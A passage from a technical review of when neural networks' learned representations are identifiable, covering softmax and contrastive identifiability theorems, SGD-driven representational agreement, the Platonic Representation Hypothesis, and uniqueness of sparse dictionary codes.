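They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, retraining after each round. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more regular, symmetric units. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this structure at the same size. The best network depth also differed for each picture.

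Do and colleagues call the earlier evidence for unified representations limited because people had curated the Picbreeder images. They found partly orderly features for other pictures too, but these were weaker for natural scenes. Their numerical score depends on how a vision-language model classifies a picture after a weight changes, for example whether it still shows a skull.

Changing the objective can also help. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network both to do its task and to make its hidden activations easy to reconstruct for an autoencoder trained on them. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units and nearly the same output. Lehman and Stanley worked on both this paper and the skull experiment, which had suggested that open-ended search might be necessary.

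Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, a typical run took about 79,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on held-out problems. With the autoencoder term added, the median run reached that accuracy about 12 times faster. The speedup is a clear benefit for learning, but it doesn't directly measure whether the features are unified or factored.

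### Why optimal softmax models agree

The skull networks show how much the output can leave open. Yet for some models the objective fixes the last hidden layer up to a linear map, as Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021. Their result covers classifiers and language models that predict the next token with a softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·w_y) / Σₖ exp(h(x)·wₖ),

where h(x) is the last hidden layer, with m dimensions, and w_y is the weight vector for label y. For a language model, the labels are the tokens in its vocabulary.

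With unlimited data, and a class of models that can represent the true probabilities, the cross-entropy loss is lowest only when p(y | x) equals them. Any two optimal models, (h, w) and (h′, w′), therefore have the same output probabilities. Take logarithms and subtract the equation for a reference label 0. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

h(x)·(w_y − w₀) = h′(x)·(w′_y − w′₀).

Now choose m other labels for which the vectors w_y − w₀ are linearly independent. Put these vectors into the columns of a matrix L, and the corresponding vectors for the other model into L′. Then

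Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x), so h(x) = A·h′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every input. It is invertible if the values of h(x) span all m dimensions. The objective therefore determines the representation up to a linear map, whatever optimiser finds the solution.

The proof requires the label weights to be diverse. If h gains a coordinate that the readout ignores, every label has zero weight on that coordinate, so L is singular and the proof doesn't apply. A language model with 768 dimensions and 50,000 tokens has more than enough labels. In a ten-class classifier with 512 dimensions, the differences between label weights span at most nine dimensions, so at least 503 remain free. According to Nelson and colleagues, later work by Marconato and colleagues extends the result to subspaces of this kind.

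The proof resembles the one for iVAE, in which subtracting the log-densities of two segments cancels the Jacobian. However, both sides of the equation here come from trained networks, whereas one side of the iVAE equation comes from the true data-generating process. The theorem therefore relates two trained models to each other, but not to the true process.

A representation can be statistically identifiable without being structurally identifiable. For example, let z be a latent factor with a standard Gaussian distribution, and suppose the log-odds between two labels are z². Every optimal model with a one-dimensional last layer then has h(x) = a·z² for some nonzero a, so the representations from any two such models have a correlation of 1 or −1. But their correlation with z is zero, and no decoder could recover the sign of z from them.

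### When the outputs only nearly match

In practice, training stops short of the optimum, so different runs produce output probabilities that are close but not equal. Researchers usually measure the gap between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for cross-entropy is also the excess loss. According to Nelson and colleagues' summary, Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a small divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their last layers are close to linearly related.

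This can happen in a model with three labels. Let the logits, which are the scores before the softmax, be 0, h₁ and h₂, so that the last layer is (h₁, h₂). Suppose h₂ stays between −25 and −20 for every input, which makes the third label very rare. Two models could have the same h₁ while their values of h₂ vary in unrelated ways. No linear map would then turn one last layer into the other, yet the divergence between their outputs would be less than 10⁻⁸ for every input.

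The derivation for optimal models used log-odds, which differ here by as much as 5. The divergence barely reflects this difference because it multiplies each log-ratio by the label's probability, which is at most about two in a billion for this label. Language models assign very low probabilities to most tokens in most contexts, so many differences of this kind could be hidden.

Nielsen and colleagues also derived a distance between output distributions that, when small, does guarantee similar last layers. In this example, it would have to weight the rare label more heavily than the divergence does. Two models with nearly equal losses aren't necessarily close by this distance.

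### Earlier layers and individual coordinates

The softmax result covers only the last layer, from which the logits are computed linearly. Theorem 1 of Nelson and colleagues addresses earlier layers. It assumes that every optimal solution has the same output function, which holds for squared error, for example, if the network can represent the average label for each input. It also assumes that the readout r, which maps the chosen hidden layer to the output, roughly preserves local distances, stretching or shrinking them by at most a factor of 1 + L.

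Two optimal solutions then satisfy r(h(x)) = r′(h′(x)). Going from h to the output through r, and back to h′ by undoing r′, changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that preserves all distances is rigid, so one that nearly does should be close to rigid. The theorem accordingly gives a match up to a rigid map, to within

ε = C·√((1 + L)² − 1),

where C doesn't depend on the model. If L = 0, the match is exact. But the bound grows quickly at first, so a distortion of only 1% (L = 0.01) already allows an error of 0.14·C.

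The assumption rules out both earlier sources of ambiguity. A readout that ignores part of the hidden layer shrinks some distances to zero, and inserting T and T⁻¹ generally changes how much the readout stretches distances, unless T is close to a rotation. Nelson and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to test on a real network, but point out that several common regularisation methods push networks towards satisfying it.

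Theorem 2 uses linear ICA to remove the remaining rotation. If the representations of optimal solutions match up to a linear map with error ε, then whitening them and applying ICA makes them match up to a signed permutation with error Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the representation's covariance and on the contrast function.

ICA can be used this way even when the hidden coordinates are not mixtures of independent sources. In the earlier five-point example, it reliably found the same axes even though no independent components existed. ICA can therefore give separate runs the same coordinates, but this agreement does not give the coordinates any meaning outside the network. ICA still cannot choose an axis within a Gaussian part of the representation.

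Nelson and colleagues report that near-identifiability also holds in off-the-shelf pretrained models, and that ICA can resolve much of the remaining linear ambiguity in practice. In their synthetic experiments on autoencoders, hyperparameters and regularisation affected the size of the error ε as the theory predicts. Any two bounded representations match to within some tolerance, so near-identifiability is informative only when ε is small compared with the spread of the representations.

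### Agreement that comes from the optimiser

An optimiser can also lead networks to learn matching representations when the loss does not require it. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proved this for an embedded deep linear network. This model is a stack of trainable linear layers between two frozen, invertible matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger network.

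Two such networks learn to predict the same noisy labels from different views of the same inputs, where each view is an invertible linear transformation of the data. The networks can differ in depth, width and frozen matrices, but each layer must be at least as wide as the rank of the true map from inputs to labels. The squared error has infinitely many minima, because a matrix and its inverse can be inserted between any two trainable layers without changing the output. At almost all of these minima, the two networks' representations don't match.

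SGD takes steps of finite size and uses a few noisy examples at a time. Ziyin and Chuang approximate its effect by adding a small term to the loss:

E[ℓ] + η·E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is the step size. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients for different examples cancel, but they are not individually zero if the labels are noisy. The added term therefore favours some minima over others.

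Let f(x) = a·w·x be a network with one weight per layer, where x has variance 1 and the labels are vx plus independent noise with variance σ². Every minimum of the average loss has aw = v, but the ratio between a and w can vary. The added term is proportional to σ²(a² + w²). Among these minima, it is smallest when a and w have the same magnitude, so it selects that ratio.

Likewise, multiplying one layer by a matrix and the next by its inverse makes one part of the gradient term grow while another shrinks, and the balance between them fixes the representation up to a rotation. Ziyin and Chuang prove that, in the limit of small η, the dot product h(x)·h(x′) between the representations of any two examples is the same in every hidden layer of both networks, up to a constant factor.

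The shared representation depends on the labels and their noise. In the coin example with labels (3z1, z2) and equal, independent noise on both, solving the two-layer case gives h = (√3·z1, z2), up to a rotation and an overall scale. If the labels are (3x1, x2) instead, the result is (√3·x1, x2). With the first labels but noise three times larger on 3z1, the result is (3z1, z2). Separate networks agree perfectly in each case, but the representation they agree on differs across the three cases, even though the process that generated the inputs stays the same.

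Ziyin and Chuang note that the perfect match fails if the size of the prediction error depends on the input, as it often would when a linear network learns a nonlinear task. Weight decay can also disturb the match, because it balances the sizes of the weights while SGD balances the sizes of the gradients. The proof analyses minima of the approximate objective rather than following SGD step by step.

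Experiments could distinguish this kind of agreement from the softmax result. The softmax theorem would allow one run to learn (x1, x2) and another to learn (10·x1, x2), since a linear map connects them. But their dot products differ, so CKA, a similarity score based on dot products, would be 0.71 instead of 1. Training a linear network with very small steps preserves any initial imbalance between the layers. If the optimiser makes the dot products match, runs that start with different imbalances should have different dot products.

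### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that large models trained on more and more data are converging on the same representation, even when their architectures and types of data differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. One piece of evidence is that the similarities between image captions in a language model partly match the similarities between the images in a vision model. Ziyin and Chuang also cite work that found similarities between AI models and biological brains, but they describe the alignment measured between models so far as rather weak.

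The theorems above explain only part of this. The softmax result applies to two models that predict the same labels from the same inputs, so it could help explain why two language models trained on the same text agree, but not why a language model agrees with an image model. Theorem 1 of Nelson and colleagues likewise compares solutions to a single training problem. Ziyin and Chuang allow different inputs, but both networks must predict the same labels, and an invertible linear map must connect the inputs. No such map exists between captions and images, because a caption omits most of an image's details.

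The name of the hypothesis suggests another explanation, that the models agree because they have recovered the same latent factors. Agreement alone is weak evidence for this. In the z² example, all optimal runs agreed on a quantity that was uncorrelated with the true factor. An image model and a caption model could also learn similar representations because images and captions both reflect which objects tend to appear together, even if neither model separates the factors behind those patterns.

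Ziyin and Chuang cite a later test that found no alignment between models trained on completely unrelated data. This counts against the idea that similar architectures or optimisers are enough to produce alignment. It doesn't distinguish between the other explanations, because unrelated datasets share neither labels nor latent factors. A more useful test would keep the latent factors the same while changing the labels. The softmax theorem and the linear-network proof both allow the representations to diverge in that case, whereas models that had recovered all the factors should still align.

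The AI models in these comparisons all come from gradient-based training, so their agreement may partly reflect which solutions such training tends to reach. The evolved and trained skull networks differed internally even though their outputs were the same. Gradient-based training less easily explains similarity to brains, which do not learn by running SGD on a dataset, but a weak similarity could also come from broad statistics of the images or text.

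## When ordinary training recovers the true factors

The theorems in the previous section compare trained networks with one another. A theorem about the true latent factors must also assume something about how the data were generated. Researchers have proved several such theorems for common training losses, and most use the same argument. At the optimum, the network's scores match the logarithm of some ratio of probabilities in the data. If the assumed data-generating process makes that logarithm a simple function of the latent factors, the representation must be a simple function of them too.

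### Contrastive learning on a sphere

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data by setting it a task built from the data themselves. In SimCLR, a well-known method for images, a program makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours. Engineers call these alterations augmentations. The network learns to give the two copies similar representations and to keep copies of different photographs apart. For a copy x with partner x⁺, the loss is

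−log [exp(h(x)·h(x⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(h(x)·h(xⱼ)/τ)],

where the sum runs over the partner and many unrelated images, h(x) has length 1, and τ is a constant called the temperature.

According to Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, nobody had identifiability in mind when SimCLR appeared. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues found a data-generating process that SimCLR's loss inverts. In their model, the mixing function is invertible and the latent vector z is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. Given z, its partner z⁺ has a density proportional to exp(κ z·z⁺). This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. A larger κ keeps z⁺ closer to z.

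Minimising the loss trains the network to identify which candidate is the partner. The best score for a candidate with latent vector z′ is log p(z′ | z) − log p(z′), plus any term that depends only on z. Since p(z′) is the same everywhere on the sphere, this score is κ z·z′ plus a constant. With unlimited unrelated images and τ = 1/κ, the loss is therefore lowest when h(x)·h(x′) = z·z′ for every pair of images. Only rotations and reflections preserve all dot products, so the network recovers z up to one of these.

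No method could do better on this process, because rotating every latent vector leaves both of the assumed distributions unchanged. That symmetry also makes the model unrealistic. The model assumes that augmentations change all directions equally, but a large crop moves an object a long way within the frame and hardly affects its colour. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues raise this objection themselves and note that Rusak and colleagues extended the theorem in 2024 to augmentations that change some factors more than others.

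### Content and style

In the same year as Zimmermann's theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a result that assumes much less about the shape of the distributions. They divide the latent factors into content, which the augmentations never change, and style, which they may change. The network h has as many outputs as content factors, each between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖² minus the entropy of h(x).

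The squared distance is zero only if h ignores every style factor that can change. Giving every image the same representation would also make the distance zero, but the entropy term prevents this because entropy is largest when the outputs are spread evenly over their range. Under smoothness conditions, a function of the content whose outputs are evenly spread must be invertible. At the optimum, h(x) is therefore an invertible function of the content factors alone.

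This holds even if the content factors depend on one another or influence the style. But the theorem guarantees recovery of the content only as a block, and h can mix the factors within that block in any invertible way, including nonlinearly.

The engineer's choice of augmentations determines which factors count as content. In the renderer example, cropping makes the object's position a style factor, and colour distortion does the same to colour and lighting, so object type is the only content left. Without colour distortion, colour and lighting also become content, even though the photographs, architecture and loss are the same. Colour distortion would therefore be a poor choice for a bird classifier that needs plumage colour.

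### Classification with clustered factors

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extends this line of work to ordinary supervised classification. In its model, each class c has a unit vector v_c in a d-dimensional latent space. Each image in the class has a latent vector z drawn from a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v_c, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). All classes are equally common, the mixing function is continuous and invertible, and the class vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane, which requires at least d + 1 classes.

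By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds between classes a and b are κ(v_a − v_b)·z. A softmax classifier with weight vectors w_a and w_b computes the log-odds (w_a − w_b)·h(x). Cross-entropy is lowest when the two agree, so

(w_a − w_b)·h(x) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

The differences between class vectors span the whole latent space, so h(x) = Az for an invertible matrix A. Roeder and colleagues used the same subtraction to compare two trained models, but here we compare a trained model with the true process. Training recovers the factors only up to a linear map because the log-density changes only through terms linear in z, as it does for Gaussian factors whose means shift between segments.

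The theorem also covers labels that aren't meaningful categories. In DIET, each training image is its own class, and its augmented copies share its label. The theorem applies to DIET if each image belongs to one of the latent clusters, and at the optimum all images from one cluster have identical output weights. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an almost arbitrary classification task is enough. The task can't be completely arbitrary, because labels assigned at random across the clusters would have constant log-odds and carry no information about z.

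They tested the supervised theorem on synthetic data. The baseline had five latent factors, 100 classes and κ = 10, and each row below changes one setting.

| Setting | Linear R² | Fits the assumed process? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.998 | Yes |
| 10 classes | 0.975 | Yes |
| 10 factors | 0.972 | Yes |
| 20 factors | 0.821 | Yes |
| κ = 50 | 0.655 | Yes |
| Gaussian clusters | 0.996 | No |
| Laplace clusters | 0.854 | No |

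The two lowest scores come from data that fit the assumed process. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the κ = 50 result to samples crowding around the class centres. The loss also becomes less informative at κ = 50, because cross-entropy hardly changes when the network gets very small odds wrong, as in the earlier example of a very rare label. At the centre of one class, the odds of another class at right angles to it are e^(−κ), or about 1 in 150 for κ = 5 but about 2 in 10²² for κ = 50.

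The Gaussian result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Gaussian clusters with equal spread in every direction also have log-odds that are linear in z, so the argument above would apply to them.

### What classifiers keep from real and rendered images

Reizinger and colleagues then trained classifiers on five standard collections of images with known factors, most of them rendered by computer. The networks learned only to predict the object's category. A linear decoder then tried to predict the other factors from a 512-dimensional layer. These are some of the correlations between its predictions and the true values:

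| Dataset and factor | From pixels | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| smallNORB, elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Many factors are clearly easier to read from the networks than from the pixels, but the theorem doesn't explain why. In dSprites, each of the three shapes appears at every position, so position gives no information about the label. The label's log-odds therefore don't depend on position, and an optimal classifier can discard position, as it would under full neural collapse. Feature-learning theory would have to explain how their architecture and training led these networks to keep it. The comparison with pixels also doesn't show how much a random, untrained network would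 have preserved.

A further experiment, which did include untrained networks, used ImageNet-X, a set of ordinary photographs that human annotators have marked for properties such as an unusual pose or texture. Linear decoders read most of these properties from two trained ImageNet classifiers at rates significantly above chance. They could also read some of the properties, such as whether a picture was darker or brighter than usual, from untrained networks or from the raw pixels. The significance tests treated ten resamplings of the same photographs as independent measurements, which probably overstates the certainty.

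Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated properties are probably not the true latent factors. The loss also leaves much of the layer unconstrained, as in the earlier ten-class example. One of the two classifiers, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 dimensions in this layer, and with 1,000 classes the loss constrains at most 999 of them. A decoder could therefore be reading a property from the remaining dimensions.

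### When the layer is too narrow

Zhou and Klindt's linear result from the first section does not require clusters. It applies whenever the true label scores are W*z and the layer has at least n′ dimensions, where n′ is the rank of W*. They also proved that linearity generally fails in a narrower layer.

To see why, fix the readout matrix U. For each z, the representation h that gives the lowest loss satisfies

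Uᵀ softmax(Uh) = Uᵀ softmax(W*z).

The average readout vector is the same under the predicted label probabilities as under the true ones. The network can solve this equation separately for every z, and the solution is usually a curved function of z.

For example, suppose there are two factors and four labels, whose true scores are z1, −z1, z2 and −z2. The layer has one dimension, and the readout multiplies it by 1, −1, 0 and 0 to score the four labels. The equation becomes

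tanh(h/2) = sinh z1 / (cosh z1 + cosh z2).

When z2 = 0, the solution is h = z1, but at z = (1, 3) it is h = 0.20 instead of 1. A large z2 makes the first two labels unlikely, so the best single number to pass on shrinks towards zero in a way that no linear function of z1 and z2 can.

The general proof considers the values of z that a linear encoder maps to zero. A network with this encoder must predict the same label probabilities for all of them, although the true probabilities differ. Zhou and Klindt show that the encoder could be optimal on these values only if every label had the same readout weights. The network would then always predict uniform probabilities, and another linear encoder would do better. The proof excludes special cases, such as two labels with identical rows in W*.

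They checked the result with n′ = 8, 64 labels and layers of 2 to 10 dimensions, using three different distributions of z. A nonlinear encoder always fitted the label probabilities better than a linear one when the layer had fewer than eight dimensions, but both fitted them almost perfectly when it had eight or more.

These theorems require a wide enough layer, which is more likely when the labels depend on few latent factors. A classifier with ten labels has n′ ≤ 9, so almost any layer is wide enough, but the labels determine at most nine directions in latent space. A language model predicts tens of thousands of tokens, which could depend on far more factors, but its layer may then be too narrow, and n′ for natural text is unknown.

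### One factor per unit

A linear map still allows every unit to blend all the factors. Zhou and Klindt found conditions under which the best solution has one factor per unit instead. The label now determines the distribution of the factors, much as someone decides to write a 7 before drawing it. Given the label, each factor is independent and exponentially distributed, so it is never negative and is usually small. The layer has as many units as there are factors, and its outputs can't be negative.

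Many solutions still reach the lowest cross-entropy. The theorem concerns the one with the smallest average squared activation, a requirement Zhou and Klindt call an energy constraint. They also fix the total within-class variance of the activations at some value C, because otherwise the network could shrink its activations towards zero and enlarge its readout weights to compensate.

The proof has three steps:

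1. At the optimum, h(x) = Az with A invertible, because the layer has no spare dimensions.
2. No entry of A is negative. If one were, increasing the corresponding factor while the others stayed at zero would make an output negative.
3. An exponential variable's variance equals its squared mean. Writing rᵢ for the mean of factor i given the label, the energy works out as

E‖h‖² = 2C + 2 Σⱼ Σᵢ<ₖ AⱼᵢAⱼₖ E[rᵢrₖ].

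Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the energy is lowest when each row of A has only one nonzero entry, which means one factor per unit.

If z1 and z2 are uncorrelated factors with mean 1 and variance 1, a unit that outputs z1 has an energy (mean square) of 2. A unit that outputs (z1 + z2)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its energy is 3. The blended unit therefore has 50% more energy for the same variance. If the factors had mean zero, the two units would have equal energy.

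Ordinary training has no explicit energy constraint, so Zhou and Klindt used weight decay as a stand-in. They trained networks on five such factors for a million updates, with ten random initialisations per setting.

| Weight decay | Runs reaching an MCC of 0.90 | Median final MCC | Median updates to reach 0.90, among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
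| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

The linear alignment was about 0.999 even without weight decay, so the runs agreed on the linear part that cross-entropy determines. How far each run had moved towards the one-factor-per-unit solution varied with the initial weights, the penalty and the number of updates.

Further experiments, all with a weight decay of 0.03, relaxed the other assumptions one at a time. Correlating the factors at 0.5 within each class lowered the MCC only from 0.994 to 0.968. Replacing the exponential distribution with a gamma distribution gave 0.990, but a log-normal gave 0.668. With a linear output layer, which allows negative activations, the MCC was still 0.968, so weight decay provided much of the constraint that the theorem gets from non-negativity. Zhou and Klindt note that their assumptions are jointly sufficient, but caution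 that these runs don't show which are necessary.

Flipping the sign of each factor at random gave the worst result, an MCC of 0.049. Even a thorough linear blend of five uncorrelated factors would score at least 0.2, so this network had not recovered the factors linearly. This is probably because the labels then affect only the size of each factor. An optimal network would recover |z|, which is uncorrelated with z when both signs are equally likely.

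Nobody knows the true factors in real networks, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If easily interpretable units are those that have recovered a latent factor, they should have counterparts in other networks trained on similar data. In all 12 directed comparisons among four ImageNet models, units with higher interpretability scores correlated more strongly with their best match in the other model. The pattern was weaker in three language models. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant. The result for image models fits the theory, but it would also appear if some image properties were easier for every network to learn and for people to name.

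### Next-token prediction with discrete concepts

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a text is generated from a list c of discrete concepts, such as its language or topic, which a position on a sphere would model poorly. The concepts can influence one another in any way. The paper also assumes that the context x and the next token y are independent given c. A context need not determine the concepts exactly, so the mixing need not be invertible.

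For every possible c, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = p(y | c)·p(c | x) / p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues take logarithms, average over c with weights p(c | y), and subtract the same equation for a reference token. The left side becomes the model's log-odds, which are linear in its last hidden layer h(x). If the token weights are diverse enough, they can solve for the layer:

h(x) = A·[log p(c | x)] + b − remainder.

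The bracket is a vector with one entry for each possible combination of concepts, and A and b do not depend on the context. If the remainder is small, the representation is a linear mixture of log-posteriors, so it encodes the concepts only indirectly, through how strongly the context supports each combination of them.

The remainder is an average of log p(c | x, y), minus the same average for the reference token. Liu and colleagues prove that the remainder approaches zero as context and token together come close to determining the concepts. They also assume that the tokens used in the proof have nearly the same p(c | y), and that changing the token barely affects log p(c | x, y).

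These conditions make the remainder small in absolute terms, but not necessarily compared with the rest of the equation. The differences in p(c | y) that must be small also multiply the log-posteriors. Suppose there is one yes-or-no concept and two tokens. The first token has probability 0.2 if the concept is present and 0.1 if it is absent, and the second has these probabilities reversed.

| Probability of the concept given the context | Log-odds of the concept | Log-odds of the first token against the second |
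|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

A one-dimensional layer that predicts these two tokens correctly must be proportional to the last column, which levels off while the log-odds of the concept keep growing. Making the tokens more alike, as the proof requires, shrinks the last column, but it still levels off. The layer still orders the contexts correctly, so a linear classifier could detect the concept. But the layer is closer to linear in the probability of the concept than in the logarithm of that probability.

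In simulations with random networks of binary concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew and the concepts became easier to infer. To test real language models, Liu and colleagues used word pairs that differ in one of 27 binary concepts. For each concept, they computed a direction from the difference between the paired representations and trained a linear classifier. In models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, each classifier's weights lined up with its own concept's direction and much less with the other 26.

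That pattern is consistent with the theorem but would be likely even without it. The directions and the classifiers came from the same word pairs, so they were likely to agree. Directions for unrelated concepts also tend to be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between random directions is about 0.016. Neither the agreement nor the near-perpendicularity tests whether the representation is linear in log-posteriors.

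### Reconstruction followed by ICA

An autoencoder learns without labels by compressing an input to h(x) and training a decoder to rebuild the input from it. Theorem 3 of Nelson and colleagues extends their results about agreement between networks to autoencoders. Their Theorem 1 showed that optimal solutions match up to a nearly rigid map if each decoder roughly preserves local distances. Like a decoder, the true mixing function turns a short vector into the input. If it also roughly preserves local distances, the true factors are in effect another optimal solution, so the learned representation must match them up to a nearly rigid map. Linear ICA can then remove the remaining rotation if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

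This suggests a simple method of training a plain autoencoder and then running ICA on its hidden layer. On benchmarks with known factors, this method averaged 0.65 on modularity, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. Modularity is high when each unit carries information about only one factor. The method scored lower on compactness, which is high when each factor occupies only one unit. A representation that spreads one factor over three units can be perfectly modular without being compact.

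We should expect some loss of compactness if the map preserves distances. An object's orientation, for example, returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a continuous representation of it needs two coordinates, like the sine and cosine pairs in modular addition. The distance assumption is doubtful for images. Moving a large object by one pixel changes more of the picture than moving a small one, so the mixing function stretches position by an amount that depends on size. The recipe's success on rendered images therefore suggests that it can work despite some stretching, though the average gain was a modest 0.06 on one score.

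### How much the assumed process contributes

The classification theorems assume that the labels' log-odds are linear in the latent factors, which is why an optimal network recovers those factors. If the log-odds were z³ for a standard Gaussian factor z, the network would recover z³ instead of z. A linear regression of z on that representation has an R² of only 0.60, although the representation determines z exactly.

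The claim that z³ was the real factor all along fails for a simulation, because the programmer chose z. It is harder to dismiss for photographs, since nobody has an independent list of factors and their units. But it turns the theorem into a definition, in which the true factors are whatever makes the label's log-odds linear, so relabelling the same photographs would change the true factors.

The linear assumption is also hard to reconcile with many real datasets. If an image's category is certain, its log-odds are infinite and no finite weights minimise the cross-entropy. The theorems therefore require labels that remain uncertain given the factors. This is reasonable when the label is the next word in a sentence, but not when it is the shape of a rendered square.

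### Gaps between theory and practice

Even if the assumed process is right, the theorems describe only the global optimum with unlimited data. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues list practical questions that the theorems leave unanswered, several of which are directly relevant to whether ordinary training recovers the factors.

Identifiability theory leaves out initialisation and training dynamics, and the weight-decay experiments show how much they can matter. Theories of training dynamics exist for simple, mostly linear models, but researchers have not connected them to identifiability results.

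Self-supervised networks sometimes fail to learn certain latent factors and use only some of their dimensions, which is called dimensional collapse. The theorem for contrastive learning implies that this can't happen at the optimum, so it can't explain why training leads to collapse. But we can use it to describe a collapse by listing the factors the network didn't learn.

Almost no results establish how many samples are needed to recover the true factors. The batch size affects contrastive learning in practice, but the theorem assumes an unlimited number of unrelated images. The diversity of the data also matters, since a small set of photographs from new settings may add more of the variation that identifiability proofs rely on than a million more from the same few settings.

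Engineers usually remove the last few layers of a self-supervised network after training, because an earlier layer works better for other tasks. The contrastive theorem covers the output of those removed layers. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues' theorem covers the layer before the linear readout, which they consider an advantage because that is the layer people keep.

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues also respond to the broader criticism that progress in machine learning comes from experiments and scale, and that theorems about idealised processes don't carry over to practice. They concede that current identifiability theory can't explain the success of self-supervised learning. They argue for extending the theory into one they call singular identifiability theory, which so far is a research programme without its own theorems.

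Their main defence is that the theorems expose assumptions that engineers make without noticing. For example, Zimmermann's proof made explicit that augmentations must affect all factors equally, which let others see that cropping violates this and look for a weaker condition. The von Kügelgen result likewise lets an engineer predict, before training, which factors a given augmentation will remove.

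They also point to applications in neuroimaging, genomics and climate science, where researchers want the correct mechanism and not just accurate predictions. These applications are reasons to value identifiability theory, but they are less relevant to ordinary training. Scientists in these fields typically choose a model because its assumptions suit their data, for example by using recordings from several time segments. An engineer who trains a standard classifier on photographs makes no such choice, so the theorems apply only if the photographs and labels happen to satisfy the assumptions.

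## Decomposing a trained network's activations

The theorems in the previous section concern the latent factors behind a network's inputs. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, face a similar problem in which the data are the network's own activations. They model the activation vector at one layer as

a = Ds.

The matrix D is called a dictionary. Each of its columns is a direction in activation space, and the code s holds the coefficients. The equation has the same form as linear ICA's x = Az, but D has more columns than rows because a layer in superposition holds more features than it has dimensions. The coefficients need not be independent, but at most k of them can be nonzero for any one input. Researchers in blind source separation, the field that includes ICA, call this problem sparse component analysis, according to *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete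 Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013).

### When the sparse code is unique

In linear ICA, knowing the mixing matrix A is enough to recover the sources, because A can be inverted. A dictionary D with more columns than rows has no inverse, so infinitely many codes produce the same activations even if D is known, though requiring the code to be sparse can single out one of them.

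The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, a code with at most k nonzero entries is unique if spark(D) > 2k. To see why, suppose that Ds = Ds′ for two such codes. Then D(s − s′) = 0, and s − s′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the codes differed, 2k or fewer columns of D would be linearly dependent, which contradicts spark(D) > 2k.

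For example, take three directions in a plane: d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). No two are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. With k = 1, the activation (3, 4) has only one code, 5·d3. With k = 2, it has a second code, 3·d1 + 4·d2. In m dimensions the spark is at most m + 1, so the condition fails whenever k exceeds m/2.

Toy models of superposition often learn pairs of opposite directions, and a dictionary containing such a pair has a spark of 2. The condition then fails even for k = 1, because 3·d equals −3·(−d). Most sparse autoencoders avoid this ambiguity by requiring the coefficients to be non-negative.

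### Learning the dictionary too

A sparse autoencoder learns D together with an encoder that computes the code:

s = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Ds + c.

The standard version minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ sᵢ,

with the columns of D held at length 1. The penalty keeps most coefficients at zero but also shrinks the others. If one unit is active and its true coefficient is 1, the loss is lowest at 1 − λ/2. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the shrinkage in a small model by refitting the active coefficients to minimise reconstruction error alone. They grew by 22.5% on average in the penalised autoencoder and hardly changed in the TopK one.

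Even if D meets the spark condition, the encoder may not find the sparse code. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of reading k active features out of n. Solving an optimisation problem for each input can work with about k·log(n/k) dimensions, but a single linear map that handles every combination of active features needs nearly k². For k = 64 and n = 16,384, ignoring constants, that is about 350 dimensions versus 4,100. A sparse autoencoder's encoder lies between the two because it is one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity.

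Learning D also requires varied codes. Suppose k = 2 and d1 and d2 are always active together, in varying proportions. The activations then fill the plane through d1 and d2, and any two non-parallel directions in that plane fit them equally well. If d1 also occurs with a third direction outside the plane, the activations fill a second plane, which meets the first only along d1.

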